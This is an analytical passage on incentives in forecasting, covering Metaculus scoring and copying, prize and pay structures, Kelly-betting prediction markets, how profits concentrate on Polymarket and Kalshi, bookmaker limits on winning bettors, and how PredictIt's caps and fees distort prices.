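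A platform can reward forecasters for helping one another. Sempere and Lawsen propose paying each forecaster according to both their own Brier score and the aggregate's, so that someone who improves the aggregate gains even if rivals also benefit. Each payment has to depend directly on these scores, because dividing a fixed pool in proportion to them would make the forecasters rivals again. The organiser then can't know the total cost in advance, which makes the scheme unattractive to funders. Paying a team according to the accuracy of its combined forecast also removes the reason to withhold information from teammates.

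Metaculus gives medals for comments, ranking people for them by an h-index, a measure that universities use for researchers. A score of 10 means that someone has written at least ten comments with at least ten upvotes each.

### Copying and the hidden period

Forecasters gain by copying the aggregate whenever a contest adds up peer scores. If three people have said 80%, 60% and 20%, a newcomer who enters the median, 60%, scores +27 if the answer is Yes and zero if it is No. Sempere and Lawsen, one of whom was a top-50 Metaculus forecaster, thought that a new user could reach the site's top 100 within a few months by entering the median on every question. They were describing a points system that Metaculus has since replaced, but summed peer scores also reward copying the median.

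Copied forecasts also make the aggregate slower to respond to important news, because forecasters who have thought about the news must outweigh the recent copies before the median moves. Recency weighting makes this worse by giving a copy the weight of a new forecast, even though it adds no new information.

Metaculus' main way to discourage people from copying its Community Prediction is to give extra weight to the hidden period before that prediction appears. If this period counts for 50% of the question, someone who waits for the Community Prediction can have at most 50% coverage, however short the period was. Metaculus also has a "spot" score, which uses only the forecast in place at one moment, normally when the Community Prediction appears, so copying it earns nothing.

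Ranking entrants on the forecasts they hold on a fixed date protects the contest but removes the reward for updating later. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026) ranked entrants on their forecasts as of 17 January, although many questions ran for most of the year. Later updates counted only towards Metaculus' ordinary leaderboards, so the contest's $10,000 did not reward entrants for keeping the aggregate up to date.

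Human and machine contestants can copy each other too. When Metaculus compared its Pro Forecasters with bots in spring 2026, it hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots, according to its *FutureEval Spring Results*.

### Status and prize money

The Good Judgment Project paid its forecasters a flat $150, whatever their accuracy. It also offered them status, ranking them on leaderboards by Brier score in the polls and by earnings in the play-money markets. The superforecaster title works like a prize for finishing near the top, so it can encourage the same exaggeration. Sempere and Lawsen note that people can still earn it by making more than 100 forecasts on Good Judgment Open and reaching its top 2%.

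Metaculus gives medals for peer accuracy, baseline accuracy, comments and question writing, and awarded them retroactively to the site's founding. Its cash prizes for people are modest. The table combines the prize pools that Metaculus' *Tournaments* listed in autumn 2025 with those that Metaculus (2026) announced for its summer 2026 bot tournaments.

| Contest | Prize pool | Questions | Length |
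|---|---|---|---|
| Main bot tournament | $50,000 | 300–500 | About four months |
| POTUS Predictions | $15,000 | 41 | Until January 2029 |
| Market Pulse | $7,500 | 31 | One quarter |
| Metaculus Cup | $5,000 | 35 | Four months |
| AI Pathways | $5,000 | 20 | Until January 2031 |
| MiniBench, for bots | $1,000 | About 60 | Two weeks |

Metaculus runs its main bot tournament three times a year and offers bot makers $150,000 a year in that series alone, compared with $15,000 for the three Metaculus Cups. Bots can enter the Cup but can't win its prizes. The prize money per question is similar, however, at $100 to $170 for the bots and about $140 for the Cup. A program can answer hundreds of questions with little extra work, while a person has to research each one.

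Prizes for long-range questions are weak incentives because they arrive late. Someone who values money a year from now at 5% less than money today would value a $500 prize from the AI Pathways tournament, won at the start of 2031, at about $390 five years earlier. Points also lose their appeal with delay. On CSET-Foretell, a platform for technology and security questions, a forecaster in the site's top 1% commented on a question that ran until 2025. The forecaster wrote that a quick Yes would earn a lot of points, but a No would probably take five years, and by then they expected not to care about their score. A proper scoring rule can't give forecasters a reason to be honest if they don't care about the score they would receive.

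### Paid forecasters

Professional work avoids some of these problems because it pays for time. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RFI Pro Forecaster Program* describes paid forecasters who commit 8 to 10 hours a month to questions that inform American policy. They must forecast at least every two weeks, update earlier forecasts and write out their reasoning. RAND chooses most of them from its own site, but its *Apply to be an RFI Pro Forecaster* also invites applications from people who have ranked in the top 50 on platforms such as Metaculus. Good Judgment's *Who are the Superforecasters?* offers clients forecasts from teams of professional superforecasters.

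AI developers also hire forecasters. A Mercor advertisement, *Internal Human Super-Forecasters*, offers $200 to $400 an hour to help an unnamed AI laboratory train and evaluate models that make forecasts. Handshake, a recruitment site, has advertised similar work at $105 to $140 an hour for 10 to 20 hours a week, and asks for a high leaderboard place or a notable tournament record. At Mercor's lowest rate, 25 hours of work pays $5,000, as much as the Metaculus Cup's entire prize pool, so accurate forecasters have a reason to leave public platforms for paid work.

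The same rates make a high rank on a public leaderboard a valuable advertisement for a forecaster, so people may chase rank even when a contest's prize pool is small. Employers are harder to fool if they check several years of results instead of looking for a single high finish.

Flat pay can also get people who aren't top forecasters to participate. The Social Science Prediction Platform offers $200 every six months to panel members who complete at least 80% of its surveys, which ask them to predict research results (*About the Forecasting Panel*). With 15 to 25 projects every six months, that is roughly $8 to $13 per project. Because the payment doesn't depend on accuracy, it gives people no reason to exaggerate or hide what they know, but it also gives them little reason to think hard.

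### Whether money improves accuracy

Professional forecasters' records can't show whether pay improves accuracy, because platforms select them for accuracy before paying them. The Good Judgment Project is better evidence that accurate forecasting doesn't require cash prizes. It won its tournament with volunteers who received $150 regardless of their scores and competed mainly for rank and a title. But because the volunteers were all paid on the same terms, their results can't show whether larger or accuracy-based payments would have made them more accurate.

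*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports that the project randomly assigned more than 2,400 participants to prediction markets or polls and compared them on 261 events. Randomly assigning participants to different kinds of pay in the same way would separate the effect of money from the effect of choosing good forecasters.

Paying forecasters seems most likely to help by getting them to return to old questions. People who updated often tended to be more accurate in the Good Judgment Project, and RAND's contracts require frequent updates. A contest that pays for one snapshot in January encourages careful first forecasts, but only people who would update without pay have a reason to do so afterward.

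## How markets weight people by money

A prediction market rewards accuracy without contest rules. Traders who buy at too low a price make money, the traders who sell to them lose it, and both carry their balances into the next question. Accurate traders therefore gain influence over later prices, although nobody calculates their weights.

### The price as an average weighted by wealth

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, work out how this happens if every trader follows the Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing how much to bet. A Kelly bettor stakes the share of their wealth that makes it grow fastest in the long run, which amounts to maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. If a Yes share costs $m$ and the trader believes the probability is $p$, the share of wealth to stake is

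$$f = \frac{p-m}{1-m}$$

If $p$ is below $m$, the trader buys No shares instead and stakes $(m-p)/m$.

Suppose Dana and Eli have $100 each. Dana gives an event an 80% chance and Eli gives it 50%. When a Yes share costs 65 cents, Dana wants to spend $42.86, which buys 65.9 Yes shares. Eli wants to spend $23.08 on No shares at 35 cents, which also buys 65.9. Their orders match, so the price is 65 cents. At a lower price, Dana would want more Yes shares than Eli wanted No shares, and at a higher price she would want fewer.

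The same reasoning works for any number of traders. A trader with wealth $w_i$ and belief $p_i$ wants this many Yes shares, where a negative number means No shares:

$$\frac{w_i\,(p_i-m)}{m\,(1-m)}$$

Every Yes share needs a matching No share, so these numbers must add up to zero. Solving for the price gives

$$m = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

which is the average belief, weighted by wealth. The outcome then changes the weights.

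| | Belief | Wealth before | Wealth if the event happens | Wealth if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 80% | $100 | $123.08 | $57.14 |
| Eli | 50% | $100 | $76.92 | $142.86 |

If the event happens and each of them gives the next question the same probability they gave this one, the price will be 68% instead of 65%, because Dana now has more money.

Each trader's wealth has changed by a factor equal to the probability they gave the outcome divided by the probability the market gave it. The logarithm of their wealth has therefore risen by their log score minus the market's. This difference is almost a peer score, with the market price in place of the other forecasters' average, so the logarithm of a Kelly trader's wealth is a running total of their accuracy relative to the market. The transfer of money also follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence.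 Someone who initially thought Dana and Eli equally likely to be right should now give Dana 62% and Eli 38%, the same as their shares of the money.

Beygelzimer and colleagues use this to prove a limit on how far the market's total log score can fall behind the best trader's. The limit exists because no trader can ever own more than all the money in the market. If 100 traders start with equal wealth, the gap can never exceed 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100), however many questions they bet on. A forecaster loses the same amount by giving a 99% chance to a single event that doesn't happen. Over a thousand questions, the gap is less than 0.005 per question.

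The researchers also simulated 100 traders who started with equal wealth and bet repeatedly on an event with a 50% chance. Each trader's belief about that chance was drawn at random between 0% and 100% and never changed. The price still closely followed the share of rounds in which the event had happened so far. After the event had happened in 10 of 15 rounds, the richest traders were those who believed the chance was about two thirds.

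### Too much weight on too few people

Kelly betting moves money towards accurate traders very quickly, but luck also moves it quickly. In the earlier examples, a platform should give the better forecaster 1.78 times as much weight as the average one. If both were Kelly traders, the better one would typically have about 55 times as much money after 100 questions, but about a fifth of the time the average one would be richer. Even with two equally skilled traders, one would typically have about 19 times as much money as the other after 100 questions.

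As money concentrates, the price approaches one person's forecast and loses the benefit of averaging. The guarantee is only relative to the market's best single trader, and a good combination of forecasts can do much better than that trader. Ten of these forecasters together missed by 5 to 6 points, while the best of them alone missed by 15.

Cautious betting slows the concentration of wealth. Many gamblers stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount, and Beygelzimer and colleagues show that staking a fifth of it is equivalent to betting the full amount on a belief that is one-fifth the trader's own opinion and four-fifths the market price. Deferring to the crowd is often sensible, as in an online contest called ProbabilitySports, where the plain average of all forecasts beat 99.7% of participants. When every simulated trader staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, wealth stayed more evenly spread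 and the price depended more on recent results, with a result from 17 rounds earlier counting about half as much as a new one.

### Where wealth is a poor guide to accuracy

The result assumes that traders' money comes from earlier bets in the same market. If a newcomer who made $1,000 in property joins Dana and Eli after their first bet and gives the next event a 20% chance, the price falls from 68% to 28%. The newcomer has this influence because of their wealth, whatever their skill at forecasting. Bad forecasters can also stay influential by adding money, for example by replacing a $50 monthly loss from their salary.

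During the 2024 US presidential election, one person used several Polymarket accounts to build up a bet on Donald Trump that press reports put at more than $30 million. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, found that Polymarket's probability for Trump averaged 59.5% in the last month of the campaign, 2.4 percentage points higher than Kalshi's, but they did not estimate how much of the gap came from that bet.

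Traders may also bet far more than the Kelly amount. Someone who wanted only the highest expected wealth would stake everything whenever the price looked favourable, much as Metaculus' old exponential prize formula encouraged contestants to forecast near-certainty. Most people who bet this way go broke, but the few who win several times in a row become rich and gain more influence over the price. Beygelzimer and colleagues warn that if the better forecasters don't follow the Kelly rule, a trader with a worse record can accumulate the money and make the price less accurate.

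Other people bet for fun, or on what they hope will happen. On Kalshi in 2024, the 13% of election traders who made exactly one trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. On the two main presidential contracts, they paid prices that implied a 44% chance of winning, but won 27.5% of the time. Some may have been supporting their candidate, and others may have liked the larger payout on an underdog. On Polymarket, *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) finds that experienced accounts also lose money on unlikely outcomes. The sellers may know more than the buyers, or the buyers may enjoy holding the bet, but the paper's data were not enough to separate these explanations.

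Such bets do little harm if someone with more money corrects the price, but on many questions hardly anyone trades. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that, of 764,000 Polymarket events, the busiest 1% accounted for 64% of all trading. On Manifold, a play-money site where anyone can create a market, randomly placed trades moved prices for weeks, with larger effects in markets with fewer traders. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied 6,150 Manifold markets in which people asked about their own futures, such as whether they would go to the gym three times that week. The typical market had only nine other participants. The goals succeeded 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied, compared with 0.9 points for markets about outside events. Much of the price correction came late, from the person whose goal it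 was.

Finally, a trader can make money without forecasting anything. Someone who offers to buy a Yes share at 34 cents and to sell one at 40 earns 6 cents whatever the outcome, provided both offers are taken. Market makers do this regularly. Profit also depends on when people buy. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* points out that someone who is right 55% of the time makes money buying at 50 cents, while someone who buys at 85 cents has to be right more than 85% of the time. In the working paper it summarises, many ordinary traders picked the right side more often than not but still lost money because they bought after the price had moved.

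### Who makes the money on Polymarket

Polymarket's trades are public, so researchers can measure how the money is distributed. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* covers 1.14 billion transaction records and 3.1 million wallets, the accounts that hold traders' money. The top 1% of wallets accounted for 79.2% of the money traders put in. One person can own several wallets, so the true concentration among people is probably higher. Large stakes do not necessarily mean better information, according to the paper.

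Researchers at London Business School and Yale studied 1.7 million accounts and $13.7 billion of trading between 2023 and 2025 to find out how many traders have better information. Gomez-Cram, one of the researchers, summarises the study in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* They included accounts with at least ten trades and compared the direction of each account's trades with random trading (LeCompte, 2026, *Wisdom of a Few?*). According to The Jerusalem Post, they simulated each account 10,000 times. They classified a trader as skilled if luck was unlikely to explain the account's gains.

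About 3.1% of accounts, roughly 54,000, passed. Another 0.1% were market makers, and the two groups together took more than 30% of all profits. The researchers found that the skilled accounts' trades predicted later prices and final outcomes, and that these accounts reacted to news as soon as it arrived. Everyone else generated most of the trading but didn't make prices more accurate. Gomez-Cram concludes that the accuracy of prediction markets comes from an informed minority rather than the wisdom of crowds.

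With so many accounts, some will pass any such test by luck. If only 1% did, that would still be about 17,000 accounts. When the researchers tested the skilled accounts on trades they had not used for the classification, 44% qualified again, compared with about 10% of mutual funds in similar tests. This is better evidence of skill, because accounts that had passed by luck alone would rarely have passed again.

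The same study gives little support for using a trader's total profit as a track record. Only 12% of the biggest winners did better than chance could explain, and Digital Today reports that about 60% of the "lucky winners" later lost money. This fits the Kelly arithmetic, in which luck alone can make one of two equally skilled traders many times richer than the other. A platform that wanted to hire or copy the best traders would do better to test whether each trader's results beat chance than to rank traders by profit.

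*Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) studied 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the gains. Chepkova's *On Polymarket, Being Right About Dota 2 Paid Less* reports that the data covered 2.4 million users from November 2022 to March 2026, 69% of whom lost money. Akey and colleagues later put the share who made a profit at about 40%. On either figure, the top 1% of profitable users is between 7,000 and 10,000 accounts.

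Successful traders mostly used limit orders, which are standing offers to trade at a stated price, while unsuccessful ones mostly used market orders, which accept the best price on offer. This suggests that much of the profit came from waiting for others to accept an offer. But limit orders can also lose money. Three of the researchers say in *Predictably Unprofitable* (Investments & Wealth Review, 2026) that both the biggest winners and the biggest losers acted as market makers. Someone who leaves an offer standing when news breaks will trade at an outdated price with whoever read the news first.

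Akey and colleagues also found that traders who did well in one month tended to do slightly better in the next, but they suspect this may reflect which traders stayed in the sample rather than skill. For example, if reckless traders keep going when they win and quit when they lose, the traders who remain will look more skilled than they are. These findings are compatible with the London and Yale result if tens of thousands of traders have a real advantage and most other monthly winners do not.

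Some of that advantage may come from inside information. ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket* reports that the London and Yale researchers suspected 1,950 accounts of insider trading, though these were distinct from the skilled group. Akey and colleagues think insider trading is unlikely to explain the largest winners' profits.

Neither study found that this concentration made prices unreliable. Chepkova reports that contracts priced at 35 cents in Akey and colleagues' data paid out about 35% of the time.

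### Kalshi and the 2024 elections

Kalshi gave Crane and Strumpf anonymised records of its election markets from their launch on 4 October 2024 to election day on 5 November. Unlike the data in the Polymarket studies, these records included information about who the traders were. Critics had argued that the markets favoured Trump because so many traders were young men. The traders were 86% male, and half were under 30, but most of the money came from areas that had voted heavily for Harris.

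The researchers grouped traders by how many trades they made. Returns are profit after fees as a share of the money traded.

| Number of trades | Share of users | Share of money traded | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

Among people with ten or fewer trades, those from more Republican areas put more of their money on Republicans. Among traders with more than 100 trades, who handled 93% of the money, this difference disappeared when Crane and Strumpf weighted traders by how much they traded. They conclude that the people who set the price were trading for profit, not for their party. They consider this the first direct confirmation, in a major election market, of the marginal-trader hypothesis, which holds that a small group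 of active, unbiased traders can keep prices accurate even if most participants are biased.

The table does not prove that frequent traders were better forecasters. Crane and Strumpf point out that people who lose their first bet may stop, while those who win have more money to continue. Pew Research Center found that frequent traders did less well on Polymarket, where the typical user with at least 1,000 trades in six weeks lost about $140. Of these users, 33% lost more than $1,000, while 27% gained a similar amount.

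Many of the heaviest Kalshi traders may not have been forecasting the election. Among those with more than 100 trades, about four-fifths of the money came from people who held positions on both sides of the same contract, as a market maker would. These traders paid prices that implied a 51.4% chance of winning and won 50.7% of the time. The frequent traders who bet mostly on one side won 59.6% of the time at prices that implied 51.0%, but one election isn't enough to tell whether they were skilled or lucky. Kalshi's price also stayed close to Polymarket's and Betfair's, so its traders may have been copying the price from those markets.

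Kalshi's average Brier score for the presidential race in the last month was 0.185 and Polymarket's was 0.166, while the three forecasting models based on polls scored between 0.241 and 0.252. But this is only one event, and the models would have scored better than the markets if Harris had won, because they gave Trump about 50% and the markets gave him between 57% and 60%. Kalshi also beat the models in all seven battleground states, but Trump won all seven, so these were not separate tests. In 19 Senate races, the market scored 0.090 and the best model scored 0.094.

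PredictIt, an exchange that limited each trader to $850 per contract, scored 0.219 on the presidential race, which placed it between the other markets and the models. Crane and Strumpf attribute this to the limit, which prevented profit-seeking traders from outweighing everyone else.

### Why accurate traders need losing ones

Trading in prediction markets moves money between participants, so skilled traders can profit only if others lose. *The Wisdom of Large and Small Crowds* gives arguments for and against the idea that a market would be more accurate without the losers. People who trade for reasons other than information push prices away from their correct values, so a small market without them might perform better. But without them, informed trading would pay less and fewer people would collect information.

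Informed traders need someone to trade with who bets for fun, out of loyalty or from overconfidence. If all traders are rational, start from the same beliefs and know this about each other, an offer to bet at 60 cents is evidence that 60 cents is a bad price for whoever accepts it, so nobody accepts it. Economists call this the no-trade theorem.

Kalshi's 2024 House of Representatives markets had too little money in them to reward much research. The contracts on 24 districts opened six days before the election and attracted $236,000 in total, or less than $10,000 each. A researcher who discovers that a candidate priced at 60 cents has a 70% chance of winning can expect a 17% profit, which is about $167 if only $1,000 can be staked at that price. This would hardly pay for a day of research. FiveThirtyEight's polling model was more accurate than Kalshi's prices in these markets, with a Brier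 score of 0.192 against 0.241, and betting according to the model would have made 58 cents for each dollar staked. The two main presidential contracts attracted $168 million, and betting according to any of the models would not have made money there.

Crane and Strumpf acknowledge that six days of House markets are too few to be sure that money made the difference. Still, that explanation fits the London and Yale finding that the majority's losses pay for the informed minority's work.

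People who lose money in a market may leave if their losses become too obvious. Finance Magnates' *Are Prediction Markets Becoming Too Good at Taking Money?* describes how this happened in American horse racing, where bets go into a shared pool. Professional groups with betting software won so much that ordinary people cut back sharply, and the professionals' own stakes then dropped significantly.

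A platform can also pay informed traders itself. It can run an automated market maker, a program that always offers to buy and sell and raises the price as people buy. The most common formula, by the economist Robin Hanson, sets the price of a Yes share as

$$\text{price} = \frac{e^{q_{\text{yes}}/b}}{e^{q_{\text{yes}}/b}+e^{q_{\text{no}}/b}}$$

where $q_{\text{yes}}$ and $q_{\text{no}}$ are the numbers of shares sold so far. A larger $b$ means that each purchase moves the price less. If shares pay $1 and the price starts at 50 cents, the platform can lose at most $b \ln 2$, or 69 cents for each unit of $b$. That loss is the fee the platform pays for information, and it needs no losing traders to fund it.

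### Markets against polls

The Good Judgment Project's experiments are the best comparison of markets with polls, because the same organisation ran both on the same questions and randomly assigned most ordinary forecasters to one or the other. Each trader started with $10,000 of play money, so personal wealth didn't give anyone more to bet with.

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* found that the market price was more accurate than a simple average of poll forecasts. But forecasts polled from teams were more accurate than the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and accurate forecasters, then moved the result closer to 0% or 100%. The market's disadvantage was largest months before questions resolved, possibly because traders were reluctant to tie up their money for that long. In the last few weeks, the two were about equally accurate.

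That market used an order book, in which people trade only with one another. In the third season, Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,340 people to an order book or a market with Hanson's automated market maker. Over 147 questions, the average Brier score was 0.245 for the order book and 0.211 for the automated market maker. (The project's scale runs from 0 to 2, so these numbers are about twice what they would be on the 0-to-1 scale.) The order book did worst on questions with fewer than 100 traders and early in a question's life. The automated market maker probably helped because informed traders could trade at once, without waiting for someone who disagreed.

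The researchers then compared automated markets with team polls in the fourth season, using both ordinary forecasters and superforecasters. The table gives average Brier scores on 136 questions.

| | Market | Team poll |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters (404 and 430 people) | 0.215 | 0.203 |
| Superforecasters (122 and 139 people) | 0.173 | 0.156 |

Using superforecasters improved the scores by about 0.045, three times as much as using a poll instead of a market. The difference between polls and markets was small enough to be due to chance. It also partly reflects who used each system, because most returning superforecasters chose which one to join and the majority chose polls.

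The polls were weighted and extremized (moved away from 50%). Their algorithm gave the most accurate ordinary forecaster about 16 times the weight of the middle one, so the polls also concentrated influence, but with a formula that the researchers could adjust using earlier seasons. The market prices had no such correction. When Atanasov and colleagues extremized the superforecasters' market prices by a factor of 1.32, which had worked best in the previous season, the score improved from 0.173 to 0.161, close to the polls' 0.156. If prices are weighted averages of traders' beliefs, as in the Kelly result, they would tend to be too close to 50%, as averages of forecasts often are. The automated market maker may also have moved its prices too little after each trade.

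Market earnings are a less reliable track record than Brier scores for ordinary forecasters, but the difference matters less among the best. In the third season, when all the superforecasters worked in polls, those who had qualified through market earnings were as accurate as those who had qualified through polls, though only 21 had come from markets.

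## Limits on winning accounts, stakes and who may trade

Accurate traders gain influence over prices only if they can keep betting and can bet enough. Bookmakers restrict customers who win. Some prediction markets cap everyone's stake, or charge fees that can turn a correct bet into a losing one. Exchanges, employers and prosecutors also act against people who trade on confidential information, and these people may know more than anyone else in the market.

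### How often bookmakers restrict customers

In early 2025 Britain's Gambling Commission asked some of the largest online bookmakers about accounts they had restricted for commercial reasons. Rhodes (2025) reports in *Commercial restrictions by betting operators* that the bookmakers had restricted 643,779, or 4.31%, of the 14.9 million accounts that placed at least one bet in 2024. The number of people affected is unknown, because one person can have accounts with several bookmakers.

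The most common restriction is a reduced stake factor, the share of the normal maximum bet that a customer may place. If the maximum is £1,000, a customer with a stake factor of 0.05 can bet £50.

| Restriction | Share of all active accounts | Share of restricted accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced stake factor | 2.68% | 62.17% |
| Account closed | 2.23% | 51.69% |
| Stake factor of zero | 0.83% | 19.15% |
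| Barred from some kinds of bet | 0.25% | 5.72% |

An account can appear in more than one row because bookmakers often cut a customer's stakes before closing the account. More than half of the customers with a reduced stake factor could bet less than a tenth of the normal maximum, and more than a fifth could bet no more than about a hundredth.

Of the restricted accounts, 46.78% had made a profit over their lifetime, compared with 25.42% of all active accounts. Those figures imply that bookmakers had restricted about 7.9% of profitable accounts and 3.1% of losing ones. Profitable accounts were about two and a half times as likely to be restricted, though most were not. The numbers are approximate because two bookmakers had trouble supplying the data.

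Bookmakers identify skilled bettors by a faster measure than profit, which depends heavily on luck.

### How a bookmaker recognises an accurate customer

The closing line is the last price a bookmaker offers before an event starts. A customer who pays 50 cents for a contract that closes at 53 cents has beaten the closing line by 3 cents, whether or not the bet wins. The closing price reflects the latest news and other people's bets, so someone who repeatedly buys below it probably knows something early.

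Suppose a customer buys contracts at 50 cents that are worth 51 cents on average. Each bet wins or loses 50 cents, so by the rule used earlier for Brier scores, the bookmaker would need (2 × 50 / 1)², or 10,000, bets to separate the customer's profit from luck. If the closing price also averages 1 cent above what the customer paid, and that gap typically varies by 3 cents from bet to bet, the bookmaker can compare the two prices instead and needs only (2 × 3 / 1)², or 36, bets. This works only if closing prices are accurate.

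To test whether bookmakers use this information against customers, Massachusetts regulators asked every licensed operator for the stake factors and closing-line records of customers whose limits it had changed. The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Notice of Meeting and Agenda* (2025) reports that customers who consistently beat the closing line were more likely to have reduced limits, and those who did not were more likely to have raised ones. Customers with raised limits were also far more likely to be VIPs, while very few customers with reduced limits were. The commission published the direction of these relationships but not their strength.

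On average, operators had limited 0.64% of Massachusetts accounts by December 2024. Britain's rate of 4.31% is not comparable because it includes closed accounts and counts only customers who had bet within the year. About 70% of the limited customers could bet less than a quarter of the default maximum.

When the commission asked for the same customers' records again six months later, most stake factors had not changed, even for customers whose closing-line record had changed substantially. A customer who was lucky for a few dozen bets may therefore stay limited long after the luck ends.

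### Why bookmakers do it, and what they still learn

Bookmakers can usually refuse customers who cost them money. Rhodes notes that British law does not require gambling companies to serve everyone, and that discrimination law does not protect people for being successful bettors. According to Gaming Intelligence, bookmakers in Massachusetts have told customers that they appeared to have a market advantage or bet in particular patterns. DraftKings mentioned the timing and structure of bets. Someone who bets in the minutes after news of an injury, before the bookmaker has changed its price, can cost the bookmaker money without being a good forecaster in general.

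On 1 June 2026, Massachusetts became the first American state to require bookmakers to explain why they limit a customer's bets. A bookmaker must notify the customer within 48 hours of limiting them and give a specific reason. *If You Get Limited In Massachusetts, You'll Now Know Why* (Edelstein, 2026) reports that the regulators rejected "due to a business decision" as an explanation. A customer whose limit drops from $75 to $50 and later to $25 must receive two notices. Bookmakers must also explain limits they imposed before the rule began.

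Bookmakers can still limit any customer under the rule. The commission's staff had also suggested researching a cap on the percentage of customers a bookmaker may limit, and a rule tying the lowest stake factor to the highest. Under the second idea, a bookmaker that cut one customer's stake factor to 1% of the default could raise another's to no more than 199%.

A bookmaker that reduces a customer's stakes instead of closing the account can still see what the customer bets on. If a customer stakes $1,000 on the contract from the first section, which costs 63 cents and is worth 70, the bookmaker loses $111 on average. With a stake factor of 0.01, the customer can stake only $10 and the average loss falls to $1.11, but the bet still shows that someone with an excellent record thinks 63 cents is too cheap. If the bookmaker then raises its price before other customers stake $50,000, it avoids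 an expected loss of more than $5,000.

A bookmaker that uses limited customers' bets to set its prices is weighting people by track record, much as the Metaculus Prediction did. A $10 bet from an accurate customer may move its price more than a $1,000 bet from an ordinary one. Massachusetts operators have the records needed to do this, since they supplied them to the regulator. Neither regulator reported how often bookmakers use limited customers' bets this way, and a bookmaker that closes an account loses the information that customer's future bets would have provided.

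Bookmakers' odds can be accurate despite the restrictions. Crane and Strumpf compared forecasts for the 2024 US presidential race, including the average odds of about two dozen British bookmakers. In the final month, the bookmakers' Brier score was 0.179, close to Betfair's 0.176 and between Polymarket's and Kalshi's. In the seven battleground states, the bookmakers scored 0.195, slightly worse than Betfair's 0.191 and Kalshi's 0.182.

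But this was one election, and customers restricted by every bookmaker can still bet on exchanges such as Betfair, whose prices bookmakers can copy. The comparison therefore does not show that odds would stay accurate if no venue accepted large bets from winners. Rhodes worries that restrictions push customers towards illegal operators or towards betting through several accounts. Using several accounts also makes the track records by which bookmakers recognise accurate customers less reliable.

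### How caps and fees can leave a price wrong

PredictIt limits stakes regardless of a trader's record. It opened in 2014 as a research project of Victoria University of Wellington, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator, allowed it to operate on condition that it stayed small. Traders could put at most $850 into a contract, which was limited to 5,000 traders. PredictIt also historically took 10% of the profit on each winning contract and 5% of any money withdrawn.

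Suppose a PredictIt contract costs 93 cents and has a 97% chance of paying out. A trader who knows this deposits $850, buys about 914 shares, waits for the outcome and withdraws whatever is left.

| Fees | Result if the event happens | Result if it doesn't | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +$63.98 | −$850 | **+$36.56** |
| 10% of profit | +$57.58 | −$850 | **+$30.35** |
| 10% of profit and 5% on withdrawal | +$12.20 | −$850 | **−$13.66** |

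A trader can be right that a price is wrong and still lose money on average by correcting it. *Inner and Outer Alignment Failures in current forecasting systems* (NunoSempere, 2020) lists this among the ways that forecasting systems fail to reward accuracy.

The same arithmetic gives the range of prices that no such newcomer has a reason to correct. If the trader believes the probability is $q$, the highest price at which buying Yes breaks even is

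$$m = \frac{0.855\,q}{1-0.095\,q}$$

and the equivalent calculation for No shares gives the other end of the range.

| True chance | Prices a newcomer would leave alone |
|---|---|
| 50% | 44.9 to 55.1 cents |
| 80% | 74.0 to 82.6 cents |
| 97% | 91.4 to 97.4 cents |

The withdrawal fee causes most of the damage in the 93-cent example. People who already have money on the site will eventually pay the fee whether or not they make this bet, so the bet is still worth about $29 to them. But each of them can stake only $850. Once they have done so, correcting any remaining error takes new money, which the withdrawal fee discourages. The cap and the fee together therefore do more harm than either would alone.

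The fees also allowed obviously inconsistent prices to persist. Sethi (2016) found that the last trades on PredictIt's contracts for which party would win the presidency implied a total probability of 108%. Anyone could have bought No on all three outcomes for $1.96 and been certain to receive $2.00, because two of the three had to pay $1. But PredictIt took 10% of the profit on each winning contract without deducting the loss on the third. If the losing No share had cost 40 cents, the profit on the two winners would have been 44 cents and the fee 4.4 cents, more than the trader's 4-cent gain before fees.

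PredictIt nearly closed after the CFTC withdrew its permission in 2022, but a court injunction kept it open. O'Boyle (2025) reports in *PredictIt Gets CFTC Deal, Polymarket DOJ Probe Dropped* that a new agreement in July 2025 raised the cap on stakes to $3,500 and removed the limit on the number of traders. The CFTC tied the cap to the amount an individual may give a political candidate, which rises with inflation every two years. According to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Modifies Relief for Academic Prediction Market*, the regulator accepted that the limit of 5,000 traders could distort the data the project exists to collect. Breen reports in *Underdog Acquires Aristotle Exchange To Bring Prediction Markets In-House* that PredictIt still operates under this agreement.

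A higher cap lets existing traders move a price further, but fees still rise in proportion to the stake. Under the historical fees, a newcomer who put $3,500 into the 93-cent contract would expect to lose about $56 instead of $14.

### Whether caps make forecasts worse

Crane and Strumpf describe a sign of this problem in the 2020 election. A trader who followed FiveThirtyEight's polling model would have made money against PredictIt's prices only on nearly certain outcomes, which the fees and caps kept underpriced. PredictIt was more accurate than FiveThirtyEight on races where the result was in doubt. So the distortion matters most for people who read a PredictIt price of 93 cents as a 7% chance of a surprise.

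By contrast, *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* found that purchases at 90 cents or more on Polymarket earned an average of 0.83 cents per dollar. The trader in the example would have earned 4.3 cents per dollar without fees. Polymarket may have smaller errors because of its larger stakes, but it also lists different questions.

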